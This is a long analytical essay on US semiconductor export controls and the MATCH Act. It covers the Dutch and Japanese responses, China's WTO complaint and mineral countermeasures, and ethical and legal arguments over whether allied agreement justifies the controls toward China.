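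The Tweede Kamer also wrote directly to Congress, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) calls an unusual step for a parliament. Rob Jetten, the prime minister, announced his own appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). On 7 December, Sjoerdsma was about to cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said.

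He added that Dutch companies decide for themselves which countries they export to, but ASML needs a licence from his ministry to export its immersion machines. He made the remark in the last weeks of a lobbying campaign, so his answers in May are a better guide to Dutch policy.

### The sales at stake for ASML

China supplied 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 percent in 2026, according to the question Sjoerdsma answered in May. Digital Pakistan puts ASML's Chinese sales over three years at about €27 billion. Darroch reports that in early December JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected the bill to end Chinese sales of the less advanced machines. Sjoerdsma told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

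Either outcome would cost ASML far more than the 2023 order did. A government could sincerely believe that the danger justified the first set of controls but not the second.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, and the argument is weaker for ASML's lithography machines than for other chipmaking tools. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, so factories could switch to them. ASML's machines have no comparable Chinese replacement, in its assessment, and losing them might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. In the longer run Dassen may be right, since a Chinese lithography company would have a large market to itself.

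### Japan's different position

The Japanese government may not share the Dutch objections to the bill, because Japan's interests differ. Japan's 2023 control list already covers every modern immersion machine, so the bill's clause on overlay would add little. Japan is more exposed on servicing, because Tokyo Electron keeps full-time staff in Chinese factories to maintain its tools.

Japan might also find it harder to comply within 150 days, because it would have to draft, pass and apply an amendment to its trade act to restrict Japanese engineers who live abroad. The clause on practical effect might again help, if METI could achieve the same result by refusing licences for the software and technical data that the engineers need.

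The MATCH Act would also cover all of CXMT's factories, and so take back the concession that Tokyo reportedly won from Biden's officials.

### What the dispute shows about 2023

Dutch ministers have opposed the bill openly for months, which suggests that they could also have refused in January 2023, although refusing was easier in 2026. Sjoerdsma had the support of the European Commission and several large member states. Rutte reached the 2023 understanding without a common European position and in the first year of the war in Ukraine. Sjoerdsma also had more to lose by giving in, because the bill threatened a much larger share of ASML's sales than the 2023 understanding did.

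The Dutch government can refuse, but the United States may not respect its refusal. If Congress passes the bill and officials carry it out, ASML will lose the sales regardless. Buchanan and Keohane's test depends on how much the Netherlands would lose by refusing, which nobody will know until the 150 days have run out.

Allies have refused such a demand and prevailed once before, in 1982. As ChinaTalk recounts, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew its sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk describes the MATCH Act as less provocative, because it follows years of negotiation and threatens the profits of particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply. It also predicted that the allies would regard the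 bill as minor compared with their other quarrels with Washington. The Dutch reaction in November and December suggests this prediction was wrong, at least about the Netherlands.

The bill's sponsors headed the clause on the 150-day deadline "Exhaustion of diplomatic recourse", and under that clause diplomacy succeeds only if the allies adopt the American controls. ChinaTalk describes the years since 2022 as a "grace period" that Congress considers over. On this view, the 2023 orders were a first step, and the allies had to adopt the remaining controls eventually, though they could choose when.

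This is evidence about Congress in 2026, and only indirectly about what Jake Sullivan told the Dutch and Japanese in January 2023. If Biden's officials were right that the Dutch had agreed to limit servicing and then backed away, the sponsors may also have a fair complaint. The governments never published the 2023 understanding, so outsiders cannot tell whether the allies have fallen short of what they promised or Congress is demanding more than they agreed to.

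ChinaTalk goes further and claims that the Netherlands and Japan already implicitly accept American extraterritoriality, because they have let Washington use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through other countries. It cites no document. Even if this is true, accepting US action against smuggling in third countries does not mean accepting US licensing of exports from Veldhoven, which the Dutch foreign ministry has now explicitly rejected.

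The Dutch cabinet opposed the bill but defended the 2023 controls. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and had adopted its own controls for that reason. If the cabinet had regarded those controls as an American imposition, it had a good opportunity to say so during the dispute. However, it also had a tactical reason to defend them, because it was trying to convince Congress that it took the danger seriously.

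However, the Dutch objection must be partly to the controls themselves. The Netherlands could avoid the extraterritorial part of the bill by adopting the same controls under Dutch law within 150 days. If the government wanted the controls and objected only to the United States imposing them, it would do that, or offer to do it now in return for changes to the bill. Sjoerdsma said in November that talks with Washington were going well, so he may have offered something in private. In public he has defended case-by-case licensing and warned about lost sales, which suggests the cabinet thinks the additional controls are not worth their cost.

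The bill also gives an ally less reason to join than the American rules of 2023 and 2024 did. When the Dutch listed a machine under those rules, they regained the power to decide who could buy it, whereas under the MATCH Act they would regain mainly the power to refuse sales. In the worked example with invented numbers, the unconvinced government joined only because it valued control over licensing. If that value falls to zero, joining never makes the government better off. It is worse off by 0.4 if the probability of American action is 90 percent, and breaks even only if that action is certain. Adopting the controls under the bill would therefore be better evidence that an ally believed in them than the 2023 orders were, unless the ally acted mainly to stay on good terms with Washington.

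## China's objections and countermeasures

Before the Netherlands or Japan had agreed to anything, Chinese officials accused Washington of coercing its allies. By mid-December 2022 they had told the WTO that the United States had imposed its own controls and "also compelled other members to follow suit", as Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade*. The three governments reached their understanding about six weeks later. A week before the understanding, the foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said Washington was "seeking to benefit itself at the expense of its allies", according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*.

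### Protests to Tokyo and The Hague

Two days after Nishimura announced Japan's plan on 31 March 2023, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, met his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, in Beijing. DW's *Japan and China's foreign ministers discuss disputes* (2023) reports that Qin accused the United States of having used "bullying tactics" against Japan's chip industry and of now using them against China. He was referring to the 1980s, when Washington pressed Japan into an agreement on chip prices and then imposed punitive tariffs on Japanese electronics. Qin also called Japan a "minion" of Washington. Hayashi answered that the new restrictions followed international rules and were not aimed at any one country.

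On 4 April the Ministry of Commerce called the Japanese plan "harmful acts against China under the coercion of a certain country" and promised "decisive measures" if Japan persisted, according to Ma's *China seriously concerned about Japan's planned export restrictions* (2023). Japan issued its order on 23 May anyway. The ministry then complained that Japan had ignored the comments Chinese companies submitted during the public consultation, as Global Times' *China urges Japan to correct restrictions on chip exports, uphold free trade* (2023) reports. Xinhua's *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the state news agency's account of the same statement, does not mention coercion.

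Later that week the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, told Nishimura at a trade meeting in Detroit that China was "strongly dissatisfied", according to the South China Morning Post. The Japanese summary of the meeting (METI, 2023) does not mention chips. It records that Nishimura asked China to release a detained Japanese worker and lift its limits on Japanese food, and that the two ministers agreed to meet regularly.

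China's embassy in The Hague responded to the Dutch order the day it appeared. A spokesperson said a "certain major country" had coerced its allies into economic containment, but that China was ready to work with the Dutch on the basis of mutual benefit (CGTN's *China firmly opposes Netherlands' export measures for semiconductor equipment* (2023)). The next day, the commerce ministry said the United States had "coerced and wooed other countries", according to Xinhua's *China urges Netherlands not to abuse export control* (2023). The ministry repeated the charge of coercion in September 2024, when the Dutch added two older immersion machines to their export control list, according to China Daily.

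These statements are weak evidence of coercion. China took no part in the talks, and none of its officials described a particular threat. State media relied on the same foreign reporting as everyone else. A Global Times column of June 2024, which accused Washington of coercion and credited both allies with "soft resistance", took its facts from Nikkei Asia and Bloomberg. Beijing also had reason to blame Washington, since doing so let it protest without breaking with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies it still wanted as suppliers.

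China's threat of decisive measures against Tokyo suggests that it thought the allies had some choice, since the threat would have been pointless if Tokyo could no longer change its mind. The word "wooed" also implies that Washington had offered inducements, which a government can turn down. At least one powerful Japanese politician needed little persuading. A week before the January understanding, Akira Amari, the main architect of the governing party's chip policy, said that Japan "must join the US" in stopping exports of advanced chips with military uses.

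### Whether anyone consulted China

The Dutch government talked to Beijing before imposing its export controls. *China expresses unrest with Dutch inclusion of semiconductors on export control list* (Zhong, 2023) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that the two countries had held frequent consultations at several levels for months. Chinese companies also took part in Japan's public consultation. China could put its case to both governments, but neither needed its agreement. The ministry did not describe any offer from either government, such as continued sales in return for inspections of the factories that bought the machines.

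Washington seems to have given China less opportunity to object. When the Commerce Department described its prior consultations in October 2022, it mentioned only allies and partners. Formal WTO consultations became possible only because China complained after the rules were in force.

China has maintained its dialogue with the Netherlands on export controls. On 25 November 2026, the two countries' foreign ministers reaffirmed its importance, according to Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

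### The complaint at the WTO

China filed its WTO complaint, DS615, on 12 December 2022. It covers the American controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment, and related services and technology, according to the summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The complaint names only the United States because the Dutch and Japanese orders did not yet exist.

WTO rules required the two sides to hold consultations first, and China could ask for a panel of judges if these failed. Washington let Taiwan join the consultations but turned Russia away because of its invasion of Ukraine, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. In its letter accepting Taiwan, USTR reserved the position that the WTO cannot review national security questions. A spokesman had already told reporters that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for such questions, according to TechNode's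 *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022).

China raised the January understanding separately at a meeting of the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 3 and 4 April 2023. Its representative asked, "Does the agreement exist?", as quoted by Ip in the South China Morning Post. If it did, China wanted the three governments to notify the WTO of it so that other members could examine it. The representative added that there was reason to believe the agreement had come about under American pressure.

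The United States, Japan and the EU did not answer the question in their replies. Kanth (2023), in *Trade*, reports that the United States again called the meeting the wrong forum and that Japan cited its long-standing trade act. The EU, which speaks for the Netherlands at the WTO, said its law on dual-use goods lets member states add controls for security reasons. Feng (2023), in *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify*, gives much the same account from a separate source.

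China had a reasonable point about secrecy. Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, requires members to publish agreements between governments that affect trade policy. This duty applies only to agreements in force, so calling the deal an "understanding" may have helped avoid it. Rutte had said in January that the deal might be "something which just happens without big announcements". But the GATT also lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so the three governments probably could have answered China's complaint on legal grounds.

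At the same meeting, China's delegate attacked the foreign direct product rule by comparing it to the United States blocking the Chinese edition of a story that a European wrote on an American computer. The comparison leaves out the military danger that Washington cites to justify the rule. It is still fair as a point about jurisdiction, because a product's danger does not explain why the country that made the tools should decide who may buy it.

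### Export restrictions and the security exception

Article XI of the GATT forbids "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on exports, expressly including those imposed through licences. An American licence requirement with a presumption of denial is such a restriction.

The milder Dutch and Japanese requirements might also count as restrictions under article XI of the GATT. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan, in carrying out its chip agreement with the United States, had breached that article by informally pressing its exporters over prices and by delaying licences for up to three months. Nishimura's assurance that Japan's measure was a control and not a ban would therefore not be enough to defend it. The measure's country-neutral wording would not be enough either, because it helps mainly against a charge of discrimination.

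All three governments would have to rely on article XXI, the security exception. It permits a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in three situations:

- the action relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

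The United States reads the words "which it considers" as covering the whole clause, so that each member alone decides whether it applies. Panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel ruling on Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could decide whether one of the three situations existed. If one does, the member has wide freedom to judge what its security requires, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection with the danger. Russia won on that test because its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency.

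The United States lost a World Trade Organization case over the national security exception in December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint there. According to Kanth, a panel found that the Trump administration had not imposed its steel and aluminium tariffs in time of war or other emergency. Later that month, another panel rejected the exception for American labelling rules on goods from Hong Kong because it found that relations had not deteriorated far enough to count as an emergency.

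The chip controls would be easier to defend than either of those measures. Steel tariffs protected American producers from cheap imports, whereas the October 2022 rules cost American companies sales, and the Commerce Department tied them to nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The United States could also invoke the second situation, which requires no emergency. A panel would then have to decide whether selling a deposition machine to a commercial chip factory "indirectly" supplies an army. The United States would argue that it does, citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, and China would reply that this reasoning covers almost any advanced product. No panel had settled how broadly to read "indirectly" when China filed, and the outcome is hard to predict.

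A panel's ruling might not settle the dispute, because the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body. That body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, so an appeal stops a ruling from taking effect. China could therefore win its case against the chip controls and still have no authorised way to retaliate. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) reports that appeals in 25 disputes were waiting at the end of 2022. In an article that Kanth quotes, James Bacchus, an American former member of the body, argued that its absence let Washington escape billions of dollars in sanctions over steel.

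### Controls on minerals

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their order, China announced that from 1 August exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China produces nearly all the world's gallium. Winston & Strawn judged in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) that the measure "appears calculated to respond" to the American and allied controls.

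Chinese officials denied this with arguments that Schreinemacher or Nishimura could have made for their own controls. A commerce ministry spokesperson, Shu Jueting, said that the metals had military as well as civilian uses, that the licence requirement was not a ban and that it targeted no particular country. She also said that China had told the United States and the EU about the requirement beforehand, according to Global Times' *US, EU informed about exports controls on gallium, germanium* (2023). The timing makes her denial hard to believe. Officials must have drafted the measure before the Dutch order appeared, but they had known since March that the order was coming.

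China's later measures targeted the United States more openly. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines, China generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The ban did not apply to sales to the Netherlands or Japan, which Washington had just exempted from its new rule. China suspended most of the ban in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but it still bars sales to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

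Rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, gave China more leverage. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, which are still required, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October it announced much wider controls, then paused them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has extended the pause until 10 January 2027.

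In return, Washington suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its list of restricted companies to any firm at least half owned by a company on the list. This is the closest China has come to negotiating the terms of American export controls, but the October 2022 equipment controls stayed in place.

### Measures against Japan and the Netherlands

Japan widened its export controls in April 2025, four months after the American exemption, much as The Asia Group had predicted. It added more than ten items, including chip-testing equipment and tools that reduce errors on lithography machines. China vowed to take "necessary measures", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025).

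China imposed its harshest export controls on Japan in 2026, but its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) gave a reason other than Japan's chip controls. On 6 January it banned sales of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone else whose use of them could strengthen Japan's forces. MOFCOM (2026) said it was responding to remarks by the Japanese leader that hinted at armed intervention over Taiwan. In February it barred exporters from supplying dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, citing Japan's "remilitarization" (MOFCOM, February 2026). It listed another 40 in June (MOFCOM, June 2026). Resentment over chips may have made Beijing more willing to act, but the dispute over Taiwan is enough to explain these measures. They should not be counted among the consequences of Japan's 2023 order.

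In October 2025, China stopped exports from the Chinese operations of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, shortly after the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions. Carmakers that depended on Nexperia's simple chips warned of shortages. The dispute was about control of Nexperia rather than ASML's machines, but it showed the Dutch government how quickly China could hurt European industry.

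In April 2026 MOFCOM also threatened to "decisively take necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies if the MATCH Act became law. It did not say whether the measures would target the United States or allies that complied.

### The burden on China in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips do less computing than Nvidia's with the same amount of electricity.

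Equipment controls explain part of that gap, since advanced chips are harder to make without EUV machines. But if China could freely buy Nvidia's best chips, Huawei's production problems would constrain a data centre in Inner Mongolia much less. Chip controls make imports scarce and equipment controls make those imports hard to replace, so it makes little sense to assign each a separate share of the missing 93 percent.

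The 2023 orders account for an even smaller share. The Dutch had blocked EUV exports to China since 2019, and Chinese factories stocked up on immersion machines before the orders took full effect. American rules had also cut Huawei off from its main chip supplier in Taiwan in 2020. The 7 percent figure compares single sites, so it partly reflects SpaceX's decision to put so much equipment in one place and does not measure China's total computing power relative to America's.

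### China's own extraterritorial controls

China's October 2025 rare earth rules applied to goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The American de minimis rule is similar, but its usual threshold is 25 percent. China has suspended the rare earth rules, but its January 2026 ban on military sales to Japan also applies to foreigners. A German company that passes Chinese dual-use goods to a Japanese military buyer is liable under Chinese law, just as ASML can be liable under American law.

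In 2022 Chinese officials said that the foreign direct product rule violated the sovereignty of other WTO members. It is hard for China to maintain that such claims of authority are always wrong when it makes a similar claim over a German trader. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports with approval that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed unilateral measures with extraterritorial effects when he visited Beijing in November. His objection also applies to the Chinese rules.

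China could reply that it copied a measure first used against it. That argument may excuse the rare earth rules as retaliation, but it is weaker for the export ban aimed at Japan's armed forces, which China imposed in response to a remark about Taiwan. With that ban, China also accepted that a state may refuse to sell goods that could strengthen a rival's military, which is Washington's stated reason for the chip controls.

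China's own export controls do not affect the rest of its complaint. Article XI applies to American exports whether or not China obeys it, and the January understanding remains secret. But China's mineral controls could face the same legal test. In 2014 the WTO ruled against earlier Chinese limits on rare earth exports, in a case brought by the United States, the EU and Japan. China had defended those limits as conservation. It now describes its controls as security measures, so a narrow reading of Article XXI in DS615 would make them harder to defend, along with the American controls.

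## Whether allied agreement justifies the rules towards China

China's own controls make it harder for Beijing to object to all extraterritorial law, but a weak objection from China does not justify the American rules. Defenders of the rules can add that the Netherlands and Japan, both democracies, considered the same danger and adopted controls too. Their agreement does less to justify the rules towards China than it may seem to, mainly because neither country could agree on China's behalf.

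### Consent binds only those who give it

International law applies this principle to treaties. Under article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties meant to create one and the state expressly accepts it in writing. For rights, article 36 presumes that the third state assents until it indicates otherwise. The convention covers only written agreements governed by international law, so it may not apply to the January understanding, but the moral principle does not depend on the form of the agreement.

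The Dutch government can waive its own complaint about the October 2022 controls, but not SMIC's or Beijing's. If three households on a street agree that one of them may play loud music at night, the other two can no longer complain, but a fourth household that nobody asked still can. Even a completely free agreement by Rutte and Kishida would not have waived China's complaints, so the evidence of American pressure matters a good deal for the allies' own position but does not change China's.

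A defender of the controls can reply that the allied orders impose no obligations on China. The Dutch order requires ASML to get a licence and places no duty on SMIC. Article 34 does not forbid an agreement that leaves an outsider worse off without obliging it to do anything, as when two countries abolish tariffs on each other's steel and a third loses customers. The reply is sound, but Washington may not like its implication that China does not breach the allies' agreement by building its own lithography machines or by declining to help American officials trace a restricted one.

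The reply works less well for the American rules. Bauer and Pandya's *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation* quotes the American statute on emerging technologies, which covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. A Chinese factory may therefore need American permission to pass an American etching machine to another factory across the road. This restricts what a Chinese company does in China, and the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot consent on its behalf. The American government could answer that the company accepted the condition when it bought the machine, but that answer is fair only if the condition already applied at the time.

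### The right to refuse trade

If China has no right to buy the machines, nobody needs its consent to withhold them. *Activités militaires et paramilitaires*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, gives this argument some support. The case was mostly about American backing for armed rebels, but Nicaragua also complained that the United States had ended aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to unlawful intervention.

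The court disagreed, holding that a state need not "continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it. It found the embargo unlawful only because the two countries had a treaty of friendship and commerce. If even a general embargo is lawful without such an obligation, so are controls on particular goods. China's legal complaint therefore has to rest on a specific obligation, such as the WTO's rules on export restrictions.

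The economist Friedrich Hayek (1981) defended a moral version of the same idea in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*. He argued that one person coerces another only by making him worse off than he would otherwise have been. A seller who asks a very high price has still given the buyer another option. By this test, a company that never sells China an EUV machine leaves China no worse off than if the company did not exist.

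Hayek made an exception for someone who controls all the water in an oasis, and for the only doctor who can perform an urgent life-saving operation. He regarded refusing such services except on unusual terms as coercion, because people count on them as a right. Murray Rothbard, a more radical libertarian, rejected the exception in a critique published by Mises Daily because he thought a monopolist who refuses to trade coerces nobody.

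ASML dominates lithography almost as completely as the owner of the oasis controls water, but nobody needs a scanner to survive, and Chinese factories can still make ordinary chips. The comparison fits servicing better. In the version Rothbard discusses, people settled at the oasis on the assumption that they could always buy water at a reasonable price. Chinese companies similarly built factories around machines that need regular parts and maintenance from their makers. A ban on servicing takes away support they had planned on, while a ban on new sales only stops them from buying more machines. Companies that bought machines in the rush of 2023 have a weaker claim, because they knew that restrictions were coming.

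The argument that a country may refuse to trade justifies only a government's control over its own sellers. The Commerce Department restricts an American company when it stops Applied Materials from selling a machine. But when it applies the foreign direct product rule to a chip factory in Taiwan, it forbids a sale between a foreign seller and a foreign buyer who both want it, and that needs a better justification than declining to trade oneself. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase* points out that all high-end chips have some American connection, so the October 2022 rules could also cut off supply through foreign manufacturers.

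Allied agreement helps justify the rules, but only for the machines on the Dutch and Japanese lists. When the Dutch government restricts exports from Veldhoven, a state with authority over the seller is refusing the sale, so the argument from refusal applies to the Netherlands as it does to the United States. But allied agreement does not give the United States authority over a South Korean toolmaker that needs an American licence under the rule of December 2024.

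A joint refusal is also harder to defend than a single one. The FTC, the American competition authority, advises that a company may decide on its own not to offer a service at the going price, but that an agreement among competitors to do so raises antitrust concerns, especially if the group has market power. The analogy is loose because the three governments were not trying to raise the price of scanners, but the reason for suspicion still applies, since a buyer turned away by one seller can normally go to another. Joy Gordon, a scholar of sanctions, notes in Afronomicslaw that during the Cold War a country under American sanctions could trade with the Soviet bloc, and vice versa. China cannot buy an immersion scanner from any other bloc.

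From China's side, the allies' agreement made matters worse. In October 2022, a factory that could no longer buy from Lam Research could still try Tokyo Electron, but the 2023 orders blocked some of those purchases. An agreement that adds to an outsider's burden can hardly justify that burden to the outsider. This does not make every joint refusal wrong. In 1977 the UN Security Council ordered all states to stop selling arms to apartheid South Africa, and few people now object that they acted together. But the South African government's conduct justified that embargo, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan likewise need a reason based on China's conduct.

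### Agreement as evidence of danger

The allies' agreement might help to supply that reason if it is evidence that the danger from advanced chipmaking in China is real. The strength of that evidence depends on how the Dutch and Japanese governments reached their view. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an observer first thinks there is an even chance that the danger is serious. A government that studies the question reports a serious danger 80 percent of the time if there is one, and 30 percent of the time if there is not. Such a report is therefore 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67, times as likely if the danger is serious. The observer multiplies the odds by this ratio, so the American report raises them from even to 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73 percent. If the Dutch and Japanese governments independently report the same, the observer multiplies by the ratio twice more and gets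 odds of about 19 to 1.

Now suppose that each ally has an even chance of just repeating the American report. It will then report a danger 90 percent of the time if there is one and 65 percent of the time if there is not, a ratio of only 1.38. Suppose instead that the allies do their own work but face a threat, and that an unconvinced ally joins anyway nine times out of ten. An ally then joins 98 percent of the time if the danger is serious and 93 percent of the time if it is not, a ratio of 1.05.

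| Evidence | Probability that the danger is serious |
|---|---|
| American report alone | 73% |
| Both allies agree after independent study | 95% |
| Both agree, each with an even chance of repeating the American report | 84% |
| Both join after independent study, but under threat | 75% |

When allies are under threat, the agreement of two more governments raises the probability that the danger is serious by only two percentage points. A single refusal would lower it much more, from 73 to 43 percent, because an ally under threat refuses 2 percent of the time if the danger is serious and 7 percent of the time if it is not. By this reasoning, Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act is stronger evidence about the additional machines it covers than Dutch agreement in 2023 was about the first ones. But the example ignores lost sales, and the Dutch may think the additional machines are dangerous but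 not worth the cost of controlling.

The actual case probably falls somewhere among the last three rows. Dutch defence officials relied at least partly on American analysis. Japan has watched Chinese forces at close range for decades, so its view of them is probably more independent, but it may still have relied on American analysis of what advanced chips would add to them.

All three governments would also probably be on the same side in a conflict with China. They could therefore make the same mistake about the danger even if they shared no documents, and a similar finding by a government outside the American alliances would be stronger evidence. Even certainty about the danger would not establish whether withholding machines reduces it, or what harm doing so causes. The allies disagreed with Washington about the response, at least officially, since they promised to examine each buyer in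 cases where the American rules presumed refusal.

### A say for those affected

Some theorists of democracy would object that the Chinese had no say in the rules. Their objection rests on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) traces this idea to a maxim in the sixth-century law code of the emperor Justinian, that what touches all must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give people a say in another country's decisions. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in American elections.

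The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that sort of consequence, and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote by how much a decision affects her. The Chinese would then probably have most of the voting power over American chip controls.

Few governments would agree that export controls require the consent of the country they target, and with good reason. A government that needed a suspected aggressor's consent before denying it access to weapons could protect itself only against countries that were willing to be denied access.

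The armoury analogy assumes, however, that China really is planning an attack. Calling a country a threat does not end its claim to be heard, especially when the government making the accusation keeps much of the evidence secret. Most of the people affected are also not the ones Washington fears. Hospital researchers and engineering students want advanced chips as well as the Chinese army, and the analogy gives no reason to ignore them. People outside China have an interest too. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) argues that societies without access to chips are in practice excluded from shaping the future of AI.

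It is not clear who could speak for the Chinese people affected by the controls. Their government does not face competitive elections, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that a state that violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to confer. On their view, even Xi Jinping's signature would not amount to the Chinese people's consent. Rutte's signature would not either, so the lack of a legitimate Chinese representative does not help Washington justify the controls.

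Narrower versions of the principle give China a smaller claim. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties inclusion to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A country's ability to build computers might qualify, but one company's wish for a newer scanner would not. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* is more sceptical. It argues that only Goodin's expansive reading is coherent, and that the principle, read this way, can no longer settle who belongs in which democratic unit. A rival principle gives a say only to the people a government commands. By that standard, SMIC has a claim to be heard about an American rule on moving machines between its own factories, but not about a scanner it cannot buy.

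Fung and Gray also describe a weaker duty, under which decision-makers must review how their decisions affect people but need not give those people a vote. The armoury objection does not defeat this duty, because a government can consider the effects on outsiders without giving them a veto or showing them its intelligence. Both allies gave China more chance to object beforehand than Washington apparently did, so they behaved better on this point.

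### Whether China could reasonably accept the rules

A defender of the rules might concede that China never agreed to them but argue that a reasonable Chinese government would have agreed. Ronald Dworkin's objection applies here too, since a hypothetical agreement can show at most that the rules are fair, although their fairness would matter a good deal.

The purpose of the rules makes this hard to show. Almost any government could accept a general ban on selling parts for nuclear weapons, but the October 2022 rules have broader aims. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that American officials meant to cut off the chips that power China's military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its broader economy. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, praise the rules and describe them as part of "an unprecedented strategy to constrain China's technological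 ambitions". Critics describe much the same aim more harshly. Lamp, quoted by Fortune (2022), called the export ban "part of an economic containment strategy", and *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China’s Head* describes a shift from containing China's rise to imposing steep costs on it.

No government has much reason to accept a rule meant to keep it behind its main rival indefinitely. The United States would not accept a Chinese rule that limited American computing power on the grounds that the American military might use it.

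A defender of the rules may say that a reasonable Chinese government would take account of its neighbours' fears, above all about Taiwan. A government that had given up any thought of using force there would mind the controls less, but the United States would also have less reason to impose them. The case for the rules therefore becomes weaker the more peaceable the imagined government has to be before it agrees to them.

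This does not fully answer the argument, because outsiders cannot see a government's intentions. Many countries that do not want nuclear weapons accept inspections to prove it. A peaceful China might accept limits on its computing for the same reason, but it would probably want something in return.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the October 2022 controls as the beginning of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, and proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty is unequal because it recognises five nuclear powers, including China, and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. But those members agreed to this themselves, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.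 Nearly every country joined, which suggests that a government can reasonably accept an inferior position if it gets enough in exchange.

The United States offered China no such exchange in the October 2022 rules. It accepted no limit on its own military computing, and a Chinese-owned factory that invited inspectors in would still have faced a presumption of denial.

A restraint on all parties might, for instance, cap the computing power that each country's armed forces could use to design weapons, and let inspectors check data centres for compliance. It would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can model both weather and warheads, and China might well reject it. But China could accept such a cap without agreeing to stay behind. If it refused, the United States could at least say that it had offered equal terms, which it cannot say of the October 2022 rules.

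### Human rights and the defence of others

The philosopher Cécile Fabre offers a justification for sanctions that rests on human rights and needs nobody's consent, in a book that Christian Barry reviews in *Economic Statecraft*. She holds that people have a presumptive right to trade, including across borders, so any interference between a willing buyer and a willing seller needs a justification. This is a stricter standard for Washington than Hayek's test. But a regime that uses what it buys to violate human rights typically loses its grounds to object to interference, and a company that supplies it can lose its own. Fabre applies this even to sellers outside the jurisdiction of the state imposing the sanction. If ASML's machines contributed enough to such abuses, Washington could be justified in stopping the sales even if The Hague disagreed.

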